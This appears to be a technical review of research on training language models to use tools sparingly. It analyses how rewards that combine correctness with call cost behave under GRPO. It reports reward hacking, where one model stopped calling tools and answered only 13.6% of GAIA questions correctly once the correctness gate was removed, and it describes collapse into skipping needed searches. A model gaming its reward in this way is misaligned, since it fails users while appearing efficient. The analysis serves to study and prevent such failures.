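A model may misjudge when to call a tool because it has no estimate of its chance of succeeding without one, or because it has an estimate and doesn't use it. Sun and colleagues looked for such an estimate in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They labelled each task by whether the model could do it without a tool, then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the model's internal activity just before it began to respond. Given one task that needed the tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time.

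The models themselves used this information far less. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive reduced its calls, but on the wrong tasks. Accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones for each reduction of one call per task. Asking a model to reason first about whether it needed a tool helped in some cases, but it cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model described a tool call without then making it.

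Sun and colleagues therefore use the classifier to decide whether the model needs a tool. If it predicts that the model can do without one, a program starts the model's response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continues from there. Across all the models, this cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. As with explicit training, a developer can change the cut-off at any time. Training the classifier takes only 900 tasks and doesn't change the model.

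Cheng and colleagues locate the problem in the same place. They trained one classifier to detect whether a model needed the tool and another to detect whether it was about to call it. In the last layers, just before the response began, the two classifiers relied on nearly unrelated patterns of activity, so a strong signal of need had little effect on the decision to call. They attribute most of the errors to this weak link between need and decision rather than to a missing estimate of need. If they are right, the fine-tuning of Xu and colleagues may have worked mainly by linking the decision to call to a signal the models already had.

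That explanation fits arithmetic better than factual questions. The length of the numbers in a sum shows how hard the sum is, and many of Sun and colleagues' hard tasks involve invented people and events. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising difficult questions without detecting what the particular model knows. The signal of need was noticeably weaker on Cheng and colleagues' factual questions, where difficulty is less visible.

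## What goes wrong when correctness and cost are added into one reward?

Xu and colleagues decided before training which questions deserved a tool call. Reinforcement learning skips that step. The model attempts each question several times, and a reward scores the results, most simply as

r = correct − λ × calls

where "correct" is 1 or 0. This is the utility formula from earlier, with λ as the price of a call. Some of what goes wrong comes from the formula itself, and the rest comes from the way GRPO turns rewards into advantages.

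### Correct answers that score below wrong ones

With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per search, a model that finds the right answer after 12 searches gets a reward of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. A model that guesses wrongly without searching gets 0. The ranking puts every correct answer above every wrong one, so this reward reverses the order of these two, even though a penalty of 0.1 looks small next to the 1 given for a correct answer.

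When a task allows only one call, any per-call penalty λ below 1 keeps correct answers scoring above wrong ones. When it allows up to N calls, a correct answer can score as low as 1 − λN. This has to stay above 0, the highest score for a wrong answer, so λ must be below 1/N. Ye and colleagues allow 20 calls per task in their experiments, which would require a λ below 0.05.

At λ = 0.1, a correct answer after ten searches and a wrong answer after none both earn a reward of 0, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, call this semantic ambiguity and warn that both advantages end up near zero. The problem is worse when the other rollouts in the group are correct with few calls, because both advantages are then clearly negative and training discourages the long successful search as strongly as the wrong guess.

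Adding the two rewards can cause problems even when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) added an efficiency term to the correctness reward. One version of the term falls from 1 for no tool calls to 0.5 for four, so every correct answer scores above 1 and no wrong answer does. They found that the model still raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

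Suppose a model gets a question right 10% of the time unaided and 50% of the time after four searches. Its average reward for answering unaided is 0.1 for correctness plus 1 for avoiding searches, or 1.1. Its average reward for searching is 0.5 plus 0.5, or 1.0. The model therefore gets a higher average reward by not searching, which lowers its accuracy by 40 percentage points, even though the reward ranks every pair of finished answers correctly.

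### One penalty, two very different effects

A developer who is worried about lost accuracy will choose a small λ. Yan and colleagues derive what GRPO then does with it. Let c be the correctness of a rollout and t its number of calls, and let a bar mark the group's mean. The advantage is

A = [(c − c̄) − λ(t − t̄)] / √(σ_c² − 2λ Cov(c, t) + λ²σ_t²)

where σ_c and σ_t are the standard deviations of correctness and calls in the group, and Cov(c, t) is their covariance. If λ is small, the denominator is close to σ_c, and the formula reduces to

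A ≈ (c − c̄)/σ_c + a term proportional to λ

The first part is the advantage the rollout would have without the penalty. Here is a group of four rollouts with λ = 0.01.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no call | 1 | +1.01 |
| Correct, one call | 0.99 | +0.99 |
| Wrong, no call | 0 | −0.99 |
| Wrong, one call | −0.01 | −1.01 |

Making a call changes the advantage by 0.02, while a wrong answer changes it by 2. Yan and colleagues conclude that a mild penalty is too weak to stop a model overusing its tools, while a strong one suppresses calls the model needs.

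The ratio of 0.02 to 2 is what the developer asked for, however, since λ = 0.01 sets the penalty for a call at a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer. The difficulty is that noise can hide such a small penalty. If correctness varies at random between rollouts that call the tool and rollouts that don't, it takes about 10,000 rollouts from groups like this one before the average effect of the penalty is as large as the random difference between the two kinds of rollout.

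The covariance between correctness and tool use also matters. In a group where two rollouts call the tool and are right, and two answer unaided and are wrong, the rewards are 1 − λ, 1 − λ, 0 and 0. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 for every λ below 1, so a penalty of 0.99 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.01.

The approximation also requires that the rollouts differ in correctness, because it divides by σ_c. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, look at what happens when they don't. If all four rollouts are correct and one of them made a call, the rewards at λ = 0.01 are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. The mean is 0.9975 and the standard deviation is 0.00433. The three direct answers have an advantage of +0.58, and the rollout with the call has

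(0.99 − 0.9975) / 0.00433 = −1.73

This is the same −1.73 that the wrong answer received in the first Suez example, where three rollouts were right and one was wrong. A hundredth of a point now counts as much as an error did there. Lowering λ doesn't help, because both the numerator and the denominator shrink with it. At λ = 0.0001 the advantage is still −1.73. (Most software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which would soften the effect only for extremely small penalties.)

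Fang and Sun call this sign reversal, because a correct rollout ends up with a negative advantage. It also happens under a gated reward, where the cost term counts only if the answer is correct. In groups where every rollout is wrong, gating prevents wrong rollouts from getting a positive advantage, since they all earn 0.

Sign reversal can also happen in a group with both correct and wrong answers. Suppose a task allows 20 calls and λ is 0.04, which is low enough to keep every correct answer ranked above a wrong one. In a group of eight rollouts, six are correct without a call, one is correct after ten calls, and one is wrong. Their advantages are +0.52, −0.67 and −2.44, respectively. The ranking is right, but the correct rollout with ten calls has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely.

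The same λ of 0.01 separates a call from no call by 0.02 in a mixed group and by 2.31 in an all-correct one. The developer doesn't control how many groups are of each kind, since that depends on the questions and on the model's skill, which changes during training. Unanimous groups are common and have no influence on the model without a penalty, but any penalty gives them a full-sized influence based only on cost, provided that the call counts within the group differ.

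### Should training discourage a correct answer?

Fang and Sun argue that the negative advantage is a mistake because it gives the model contradictory signals and often leads to mode collapse, in which the model produces only a narrow set of outputs. They therefore limit the efficiency part of the advantage to a fraction of the correctness part plus a small margin.

The ranking gives some reason to disagree with them, because it places a correct answer with a tool (tc) below a correct answer without one (nc). If the model knows when the Suez Canal opened, and three rollouts say so directly while one searches first, a developer who accepts the ranking wants the search to become less likely. GRPO does this by giving the search rollout a negative advantage, and a correct answer that used an unnecessary tool call doesn't need a positive advantage just because it is correct.

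Training cannot move probability from tc (correct with a tool) only to nc (correct without one), because the choice to answer directly comes before the answer. If the model is right 70% of the time without a tool, every 10 points of probability that move from searching to answering directly become 7 points of nc and 3 points of nw (wrong without a tool), which the ranking puts below tc.

The other groups should correct this, since wrong direct answers give the search a positive advantage. Whether they do depends on the numbers. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time unaided and always right after a search, and λ is 0.01. The search adds 30 points of accuracy for a penalty equivalent to one point, so it is clearly worth making. In a group of four with one search and three direct answers, the outcomes are as follows.

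| Wrong answers among the three direct ones | Chance | Advantage of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3% | −1.73 |
| 1 | 44.1% | +0.56 |
| 2 | 18.9% | +0.99 |
| 3 | 2.7% | +1.73 |

The search's average advantage is −0.11, so training on such groups makes the search less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation causes this. If the advantage were only the reward minus the group's mean, the search's average would be +0.22.

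The same calculation gives the effective penalty that GRPO applies to a search. If a simple policy learns only how often to search, a search always finds the right answer, and λ is 0.001, then under the reward as written a search is worth making if it raises accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. The table shows how large the gain has to be before GRPO training favours the search.

| Group size | Share of rollouts that search | Gain in accuracy needed |
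|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 39 points |
| 8 | 10% | 22 points |
| 8 | 50% | 26 points |
| 8 | 90% | 43 points |

The effective price is lower in larger groups because they are less often unanimous, and it is highest when the policy searches nearly every time. Real training is more complicated because the model also learns to search better, not just more or less often. Still, a developer who reads λ as the price of a call could be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

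In the Suez example, every token of the searching rollout gets the same −1.73, so training also lowers the probability of the sentence in which the model correctly read the date from the page. This does no harm on the Suez question, but the model may need the same skill to answer another one.

### Training until no calls are left

Wang and colleagues dropped the added term and multiplied the two rewards instead. Their method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC), uses

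r = efficiency × correct

A wrong answer earns 0 however few tool calls it used, and a correct one always earns more than 0, so a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one. This reward is gated, meaning that cost counts only when the answer is correct.

The efficiency factor compares the rollout's number of calls, m, with a yardstick, n, which stands for the smallest number of calls that suffices. Nobody knows that number in advance, so the GRPO version of OTC uses the fewest calls in any correct rollout for the same question. Wang and colleagues keep the lowest value found so far across repeated passes through the training data, which they found more stable than starting afresh with each group. The factor is

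- cos(mπ / (2m + k)) if n = 0
- sin(mπ / (m + n)) if n is above 0

where k is a constant, which they set to the maximum number of calls. With a maximum of four, the correct answers earn these rewards:

| Calls made | Yardstick 0 | Yardstick 1 | Yardstick 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The empty cells can't occur, because a correct answer with fewer calls than the yardstick lowers the yardstick. Wang and colleagues argue that the reward doesn't compromise accuracy, but they conclude only that the best policy under it answers every question correctly. A model that can't do that still faces a trade-off. With a yardstick of 0, searching once earns more reward only if 0.87q is greater than p, where q and p are the chances of being right with and without the search. If q is 0.9 and p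 is 0.8, the model earns more by not searching, but its accuracy is ten percentage points lower.

The yardstick can also only fall. Suppose the model can recall the year of the Suez Canal's opening 20% of the time. If four of eight rollouts answer directly, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. One correct guess lowers the yardstick to 0 for every later pass. A correct answer that used one search then earns 0.87 instead of 1, although the model still needs that search four times out of five. Ye and colleagues object that a yardstick computed from the policy's own rollouts drifts as the policy changes. Fang and Sun argue nearly the opposite, that the group's minimum is a biased estimate and leaves redundant calls in place. Both can be right, because a lucky guess sets the yardstick too low, and a group in which every correct rollout searched twice sets it too high.

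Wang and colleagues compared OTC with Search-R1, a method that trains models to search using a reward for correctness alone. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, each with both GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Model and algorithm | Correct, Search-R1 | Correct, OTC | Calls, Search-R1 | Calls, OTC |
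|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9% | 44.4% | 1.70 | 0.99 |

The third row is the best case for efficiency, with 68.3% fewer calls at almost the same accuracy. In the first row, accuracy fell by nearly five points. With a code interpreter on competition mathematics, calls fell by 50% to 67%. Accuracy dropped by 3.3 points in three of four comparisons, or one problem on a 30-problem test. The later version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, accordingly adds in its abstract that accuracy stays comparable "especially for the larger models". Wang and colleagues also changed the search prompt to tell the model to search only when it lacks knowledge, which may explain some of the reduction in searches.

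Tool productivity, the measure used to summarise the results, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. In the first row, it rose by 51% while the model got worse at answering. It would be infinite for a model that never called a tool, so a developer can't use it to tell when training has gone too far.

Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC from its description and used it with GRPO to train Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on harder tasks that usually take several tool calls. The 27B model's average fell to 0.01 calls per rollout after step 300 of 500. This is call-count collapse, in which training ends with a policy that has practically stopped using its tools. In a repeat run of 1,000 steps, the model again stopped calling tools altogether, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell. The 9B and 4B models didn't collapse.

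A version of the 27B model saved before the collapse did well enough that a developer who stopped training there would have reported a success. On GAIA, it answered 52.1% of questions correctly with 5.57 tool calls per question, compared with 51.3% and 10.66 calls before training.

The smaller models did not collapse, but they still lost accuracy. The 4B model halved its calls on GAIA without losing accuracy, but it did much worse than before training on question sets that mostly require linking two facts.

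| Questions | Correct before | Correct after OTC | Calls before | Calls after OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.0% | 52.0% | 3.09 | 1.51 |
| HotpotQA | 45.2% | 30.6% | 2.89 | 0.77 |
| MuSiQue | 21.4% | 15.6% | 6.22 | 1.11 |

The reward in this experiment never scored a wrong answer above a correct one, but the model still lost up to 15 points of accuracy. Ye and colleagues say such losses occur because few of the tool calls on these questions are redundant, so further cuts soon remove calls the model needs.

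It is less clear why only the largest model collapsed. Ye and colleagues trained it with a learning rate about two-thirds higher than the others, so size isn't the only difference. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and including it might have slowed the decline. Their own method didn't collapse at the same learning rate and number of steps. But it differs from OTC in several ways besides fixing the yardstick before training, so the comparison doesn't show that the moving yardstick caused the collapse.

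### Why a collapsed policy doesn't recover

GRPO learns from differences within a group. If every rollout makes the same number of calls, t − t̄ is zero for all of them, and the penalty drops out of the advantage. For example, if they all make three calls, the penalty does not train the model to make two.

At three calls, though, some rollouts will soon make two or four by chance, so rollouts with different numbers of calls can be compared again. At zero, the number of calls varies much less. When no rollout in a group makes a call, the rollouts differ only in whether the direct answer was right. Training can then improve the direct answers, but the group provides no evidence of what a search would have achieved. At an average of 0.01 calls per rollout, at most 8% of groups of eight contain any call.

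When a policy has almost stopped calling tools, the rare calls it still makes don't reliably reverse the trend. Under OTC, a lone search in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 if it produces the only right answer, but −2.65 if the seven direct answers are also right. If the search fails, it gets no credit. Ye and colleagues' training tasks need an estimated three to five calls each, so a collapsed policy that occasionally makes one call would probably still fail them.

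A falling call count alone doesn't show whether a model is becoming selective or collapsing into not using tools it needs. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model that learned to use tools for reading images began training with 0.63 calls per sample and levelled off at 0.10 to 0.12 after 250 to 300 steps. *OpenThinkIMG* takes this as strong evidence that the model had learned to call tools only when they clearly helped, but the decline is equally consistent with collapse. Distinguishing the two requires measuring accuracy on questions where the tool helps, or comparing the model with one that calls tools at random at the same rate.

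OTC's efficiency term can also work as intended. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims against figures and tables, with and without that term. Adding the term lowered the average number of calls per claim from 1.05 to 0.74 and halved the length of responses, while accuracy rose by 4.2 points on one benchmark and 5.1 on another. The test prompt encouraged tool use, and the model still made calls for most claims, so it does not appear to have collapsed. This kind of reward therefore risks collapse but does not always cause it, and there are too few known examples to say how often it does.

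### Penalties before the model can use the tool

When correctness and cost share one reward, whether a tool call is worth its penalty depends on how well the model uses the tool now. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a uniform penalty can therefore suppress exploration on hard questions, where the model has to try the tool to learn to use it. Chen and colleagues consider a strong penalty especially harmful when only a few rollouts in a group are correct.

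On a hard question, four rollouts might search four times each and four might answer directly, with only one of the searching rollouts correct. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per search, the correct rollout gets a reward of 0.6, the three failed searching rollouts get −0.4, and the direct answers get 0. The correct rollout has an advantage of +2.14, but the average advantage is −0.24 for the four searching rollouts and +0.24 for the direct ones. Training therefore makes searching less likely, even though the only correct answer came from a rollout that searched.

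This is correct by the formula, because four calls subtract 0.4 from the reward and add only 25 points of accuracy. But with practice the model might write better queries and succeed three times out of four. Searching would then earn 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 on average, compared with 0 for guessing. If the penalty trains the model to stop searching before its queries improve, it never reaches that success rate. Under a gated reward, the failed searches would earn 0 like the direct answers, so searching would still earn more on average in this group.

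Models often start out worse with a tool than without it. Chen and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models access to tools through the prompt alone and averaged their scores over five sets of math problems.

| Model | No tools | Tools, by prompt only | Tools, after GRPO for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.8% | 37.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.6% | 45.5% | 60.2% |

Fang and Sun report a steeper drop for the 7B model on GSM8K, from 61.9% without the tool to 17.3% with it before training. After training, the model reached 91.0%. Before training, calling the tool made these models less likely to answer correctly, so a reward with any penalty for calls would have favored making none. Part of the later gain may come from better reasoning rather than better use of the tool, but a developer who judged the tool by the results before training would have removed it.

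These figures make the argument plausible but don't test it. A test would train the same model twice, applying the same penalty from the first step in one run and from a later step in the other, and compare the results. Chen and colleagues' main experiments instead compare their full method with other ways of training tool use, but not with OTC, their own example of a method that penalises tool use.

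They also describe the reverse of collapse, in which the model keeps using tools it doesn't need. In ordinary training with tools, very few rollouts avoid the tool completely, so a group seldom shows whether the model could have answered without it. If every rollout in a group searches once and succeeds, the model has no reason to stop searching, even if it already knew the answer. Their method makes at least two of every 16 rollouts answer without tools and reduces the penalty on questions that most rollouts get wrong.

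## Can training keep correctness first?

Researchers have tried to fix the summed reward in two ways. Some change the reward itself so that saving a call earns nothing unless the answer is correct. Others change how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Both approaches aim to put correctness first when scoring finished answers. The harder problem is stopping a model from dropping a useful search when it gains more reward from skipping the call than it loses from lower accuracy.

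### Rewarding thrift only when the answer is right

OTC's gated reward multiplied correctness and efficiency together, while Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, add them. They score each answer by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far its words overlap with the reference answer, and treat 0.8 or more as correct. A correct answer earns

0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × e^(−0.75 × surplus calls)

As in OTC, surplus calls are those beyond the fewest used in any correct rollout for that question so far. A perfect answer gets a reward of 1 with no surplus calls, 0.74 with one and 0.61 with two, and the reward stays above 0.5 however many there are. Answers below the threshold get only the first term, which is less than 0.4.

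The reward that Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, use for web research agents is a product of three factors: correctness (1 or 0), a factor for calls and a factor for length. The factor for calls is

2e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the number of extra calls divided by the number in the cheapest correct rollout of the group. With 10% more calls than the cheapest, a correct rollout keeps 95% of its reward, and with twice as many it keeps 54%. Length works the same way. A relative measure suits tasks that take twenty calls or more, where one extra call matters little.

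The formula has a problem when a correct rollout made no calls, because the denominator of d is then zero. Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁸, to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, a single call gives a d of 100 million and a factor of 0. Taken literally, this means that if one rollout guesses correctly without searching, every correct rollout that searched gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. This may be rare on research questions that are nearly impossible to answer from memory, but it would be common on questions like the date of the Suez Canal.

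As with OTC, a gate that ranks every answer properly can still trade accuracy away. If a call removes a share c of the reward for a correct answer, calling pays only if

q(1 − c) > p

If a search gives the right date 95% of the time and the penalty c is 0.3, a correct answer after a search earns 0.7 instead of 1, so searching earns 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 on average. A model that recalls the date 67% of the time earns more by not searching, even though its answers are right 28 percentage points less often. With *LightSearcher*'s reward for one surplus call, c is 0.26, and the model earns more by not searching once its chance of recalling the date reaches about 70%.

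The gate does preserve the incentive to search on hard questions, because a failed search incurs no penalty. A gated reward can lower accuracy on one question by at most c × q, which is small when the search seldom succeeds and largest when it nearly always does.

Lan and colleagues isolated the effect of their gate by training Qwen2.5 7B in four ways and testing each version on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA. Two of the versions also received written advice during training. Every five steps, a language model compared good attempts with bad ones and wrote guidelines, which went into the prompt along with one successful example.

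| Training | F1 | Score from a language-model judge | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 51.3 | 63.1 | 2.16 |
| Gated reward | 49.3 | 58.1 | 1.03 |
| Advice | 54.5 | 65.3 | 2.06 |
| Gated reward and advice | 54.1 | 64.2 | 1.62 |

The gated reward alone halved the searches and lowered both scores. The judge's score fell by five points, which is probably too much to be chance with 1,000 questions. Adding advice restored the accuracy, partly by bringing back some searches. One guideline from step 50 was to search for specific details after identifying the key subjects. When both runs had advice, adding the gate still lowered both scores, but the drops were small enough to be chance.

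Xie and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without the efficiency factors. The benchmarks are sets of research questions that agents answer with web tools.

| Benchmark | Correct, without the factors | Correct, with them | Calls, without | Calls, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench-DeepSearch | 78.0% | 77.0% | 15.54 | 10.87 |
| BrowseComp | 33.9% | 32.8% | 74.10 | 47.22 |
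| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.3% | 27.8% | 31.05 | 19.51 |
| GAIA | 64.1% | 69.9% | 25.42 | 20.13 |

Tool calls fell by 21% to 37%. Accuracy fell by about a point or less on three benchmarks and rose by nearly six on GAIA. Many developers would accept the small losses in exchange for fewer calls, especially on BrowseComp, where the model made 27 fewer calls per question and lost one correct answer in ninety. A developer who puts correctness strictly first would not accept any loss of accuracy to save calls.

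Xie and colleagues also removed the correctness gate. The model then made 0.07 tool calls per question on GAIA and got 13.6% right. They call this severe reward hacking, meaning that the model earned reward without doing the task. The reward is a product of three factors, and only the gate depends on whether the rollout itself is correct, so removing it left a reward for brevity alone. The result shows that the reward needs a correctness term, but not that a gate works better than an added penalty.

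A gate can also encourage calls. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains search agents with a bonus of 0.5% of the answer's reward per call, up to 15% for 30 calls, and describes the design as correctness-first because a worthless answer earns no bonus. But the bonus can still favor calls that make the answer less likely to be right. If answers are simply right or wrong, making 30 calls earns more on average than making none whenever 1.15q is greater than p, where q is the chance of being right with 30 calls and p is the chance with none. An agent with a 90% chance of being right without searching would earn more by searching 30 times, even if the searches lowered that chance to 79%.

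### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO normally adds the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalizes each reward first, subtracting the group's mean for that reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then takes a weighted sum of the results and rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions.

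The GDPO paper's simplest example has two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. When the first rollout earns neither reward, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −1 and +1 whether the second earns one reward or both. GDPO gives −1 and +1 if the second earns one reward, but −2 and +2 if it earns both, so satisfying both objectives produces a stronger signal.

For tool calls, the larger benefit is that GDPO applies the weight after dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four correct rollouts where only one made a call, the summed reward gives that rollout an advantage of −1.73, however small λ is. With GDPO and a thrift weight of 0.01, its advantage is −0.0173 before the batch is rescaled. Rescaling multiplies every advantage by the same factor, so the thrift signal stays small compared with the signal from groups that contain errors.

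Normalising the correctness and thrift rewards separately still leaves the thrift weight, w, to be chosen. In a group with one rollout from each of the four categories, where thrift is rewarded whether or not the answer is right, the advantages are 1 + w for nc (no call, correct), 1 − w for tc (tool call, correct), −1 + w for nw (no call, wrong) and −1 − w for tw (tool call, wrong). When w = 1, the two rewards have equal weight and both tc and nw get 0. At any higher w, the wrong answer without a call gets a higher advantage than the correct answer with one.

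Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on a similar conflict, between solving competition problems and staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the models learned to meet the length limit within about 100 steps, and correctness fell as they did. The researchers then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. Here are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, a mathematics competition.

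| Training | Correct | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO but still lost some. For Qwen3-4B, it lowered AIME accuracy from 63.7% to 56.9%. With both GDPO and the gate, the R1 model scored higher on all five problem sets than it had before training. Some of that gain may come from the 500 additional steps of math training, so the fairest comparison would be with a model trained for correctness alone, which the results table does not include.

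The gate also made the weights work as expected. Without it, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the R1 model exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, whatever its weight. With the gate, which made the length reward depend on a correct answer, lowering that reward's weight steadily weakened the length constraint.

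A simpler remedy is to subtract the group's mean and skip the division. In the earlier example of a search that adds 30 points of accuracy, this changed the search's average advantage from negative to positive. Liu and colleagues tried it while training Qwen2.5 1.5B to write tool calls, with one reward for the right call and another for the required format. In five runs, the models never learned the format, whereas models trained with standard GRPO followed it 76.3% of the time and those trained with GDPO 80.7%. The call reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which probably explains much of the failure. A developer who combines a correctness reward of 1 with a small λ creates a similar imbalance on purpose, so skipping the division may leave the cost signal too weak to learn from.

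### Comparing correct answers only with each other

The method that Yan and colleagues propose, Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), combines the gate with separate normalisation. It computes two advantages for each rollout:

1. The accuracy advantage compares the rollout with the whole group. Its reward is 90% for a correct answer and 10% for following the format.
2. The thrift advantage compares a correct rollout only with the other correct ones. Its reward is 1 / (calls + 1), so no calls earn 1, one call earns 0.5 and two earn 0.33. Wrong rollouts get a thrift advantage of 0, and so does everyone if fewer than two rollouts are correct.

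Training then adds the two losses, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for efficient tool use. Yan and colleagues leave wrong rollouts out of the tool-use comparison because those rollouts score zero, which would lower the mean and could make a correct rollout with unnecessary tool calls look efficient.

They call the two signals orthogonal, meaning that neither interferes with the other. A hypothetical group of twenty rollouts, all of which follow the format, can test this. Ten answer without calling a tool, and five of them are correct. The other ten make one call each, and nine of them are correct.

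| Rollouts | Number | Accuracy advantage | Thrift advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, right | 5 | +0.655 | +1.342 |
| Unaided, wrong | 5 | −1.528 | 0 |
| One call, right | 9 | +0.655 | −0.745 |
| One call, wrong | 1 | −1.528 | 0 |

The claim is exactly right in one sense. If we multiply each rollout's two advantages and add up the twenty products, the total is zero, so the two sets of advantages, treated as vectors, are at right angles. This is true of every group where all rollouts follow the format, because the correct rollouts share one accuracy advantage and their thrift advantages sum to zero.

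But the model doesn't have a separate set of parameters for each advantage. Both act on the same early choice between calling and answering. The accuracy advantages of the ten calling rollouts add up to +4.36, and their thrift advantages add up to −6.71. The totals for the unaided rollouts are the reverse. With a thrift weight of w, the net push towards calling is

4.36 − 6.71w

which is negative once w exceeds 0.65. Above that weight, training moves the model from a habit that is right 90% of the time to one that is right 50% of the time, even though the thrift signal never rewards a wrong answer. (If thrift counted for wrong answers too, the limit would be 0.44, so the gate helps here as well.)

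At the weight Yan and colleagues use, 0.15, the net push is 4.36 − 1.01 = +3.35, towards calling a tool. HDPO keeps correctness ahead in this group because this weight is small, although the two signals still oppose each other.

The weight also determines how much accuracy searching must add before training favours it. Yan and colleagues sample 16 rollouts per question. Suppose eight of them search and always succeed, and the other eight answer unaided. Averaged over all the ways the unaided answers can turn out, HDPO favours searching only if it adds more than about 8 points of accuracy. With a summed reward in the same group, the threshold would be about 16 points, however small λ is. A developer can lower HDPO's threshold further by reducing the weight. But the threshold is the same whether the searching rollouts make one call each or six, because dividing by the standard deviation removes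 the difference.

Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers questions about images and can run code or search the web. Its tool invocation rate was 2%, compared with 98% after standard GRPO. Metis scored higher than the original model on all 13 reported benchmarks, by 0.4 to 26.4 points. Much of that gain could come from fine-tuning before HDPO, which used selected examples and excluded those the original model answered correctly without tools in all eight attempts.

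A smaller comparison changes only the thrift weight. At a weight of 0, HDPO is the same as standard GRPO. V* Bench and the two HRBench sets have questions about details in images, CharXiv has questions about charts, and MathVista has math problems with pictures.

| Thrift weight | V* Bench | HRBench 4K | HRBench 8K | CharXiv, reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
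| 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

A weight of 0.15 gives the highest score in every column, tying with 0.10 on HRBench 4K, and beats accuracy-only training by 1.1 to 3.1 points. If Yan and colleagues chose 0.15 because of these scores, some of its lead is luck. But weights of 0.10 and 0.20 also beat accuracy-only training on four of the five benchmarks, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.15.

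Raising the weight on reducing tool calls from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered all five scores, which is hard to explain if the signals don't interfere. Yan and colleagues say that too much emphasis on reducing tool calls suppresses tool use that the model needs.

They also argue that HDPO creates a curriculum in which the model learns first to be correct and then to be efficient. When few rollouts are correct, the thrift advantage is usually 0, but it becomes active as the model improves. Activation depends on the number of correct answers and not on how the model got them, so two correct rollouts are enough even if one is a lucky guess.

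### Capping the thrift advantage

Fang and Sun set out to guarantee that a correct rollout never gets a substantial negative advantage. Their method, AdaTIR, trains models to solve mathematical problems with a code interpreter. It penalises calls only in correct rollouts and only on easy questions, then calculates the advantage in three steps:

1. It normalises correctness and the call penalty separately within the group. (The size of the penalty, λ, cancels out here, so it has no effect.)
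2. It limits the thrift advantage to 99% of the size of the rollout's accuracy advantage, plus a margin of 0.0001.
3. For correct rollouts only, it multiplies the limited thrift advantage by 0.9 and adds it to the accuracy advantage.

A correct rollout in a group that also contains errors therefore keeps at least about 11% of its accuracy advantage. In a group where every rollout is correct, the accuracy advantage is 0, so the thrift advantage can't exceed 0.00009 in either direction. This limit almost completely removes the sign reversal, but it also nearly removes the thrift signal from the groups that give the best evidence that a tool is unnecessary. The model therefore has to learn thrift mainly from questions it sometimes gets wrong.

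AdaTIR also defines "easy" loosely, applying the penalty if more than 20% of the rollouts are correct. In a group of 16, four correct answers are enough, so a question the model gets wrong three times out of four can count as easy.

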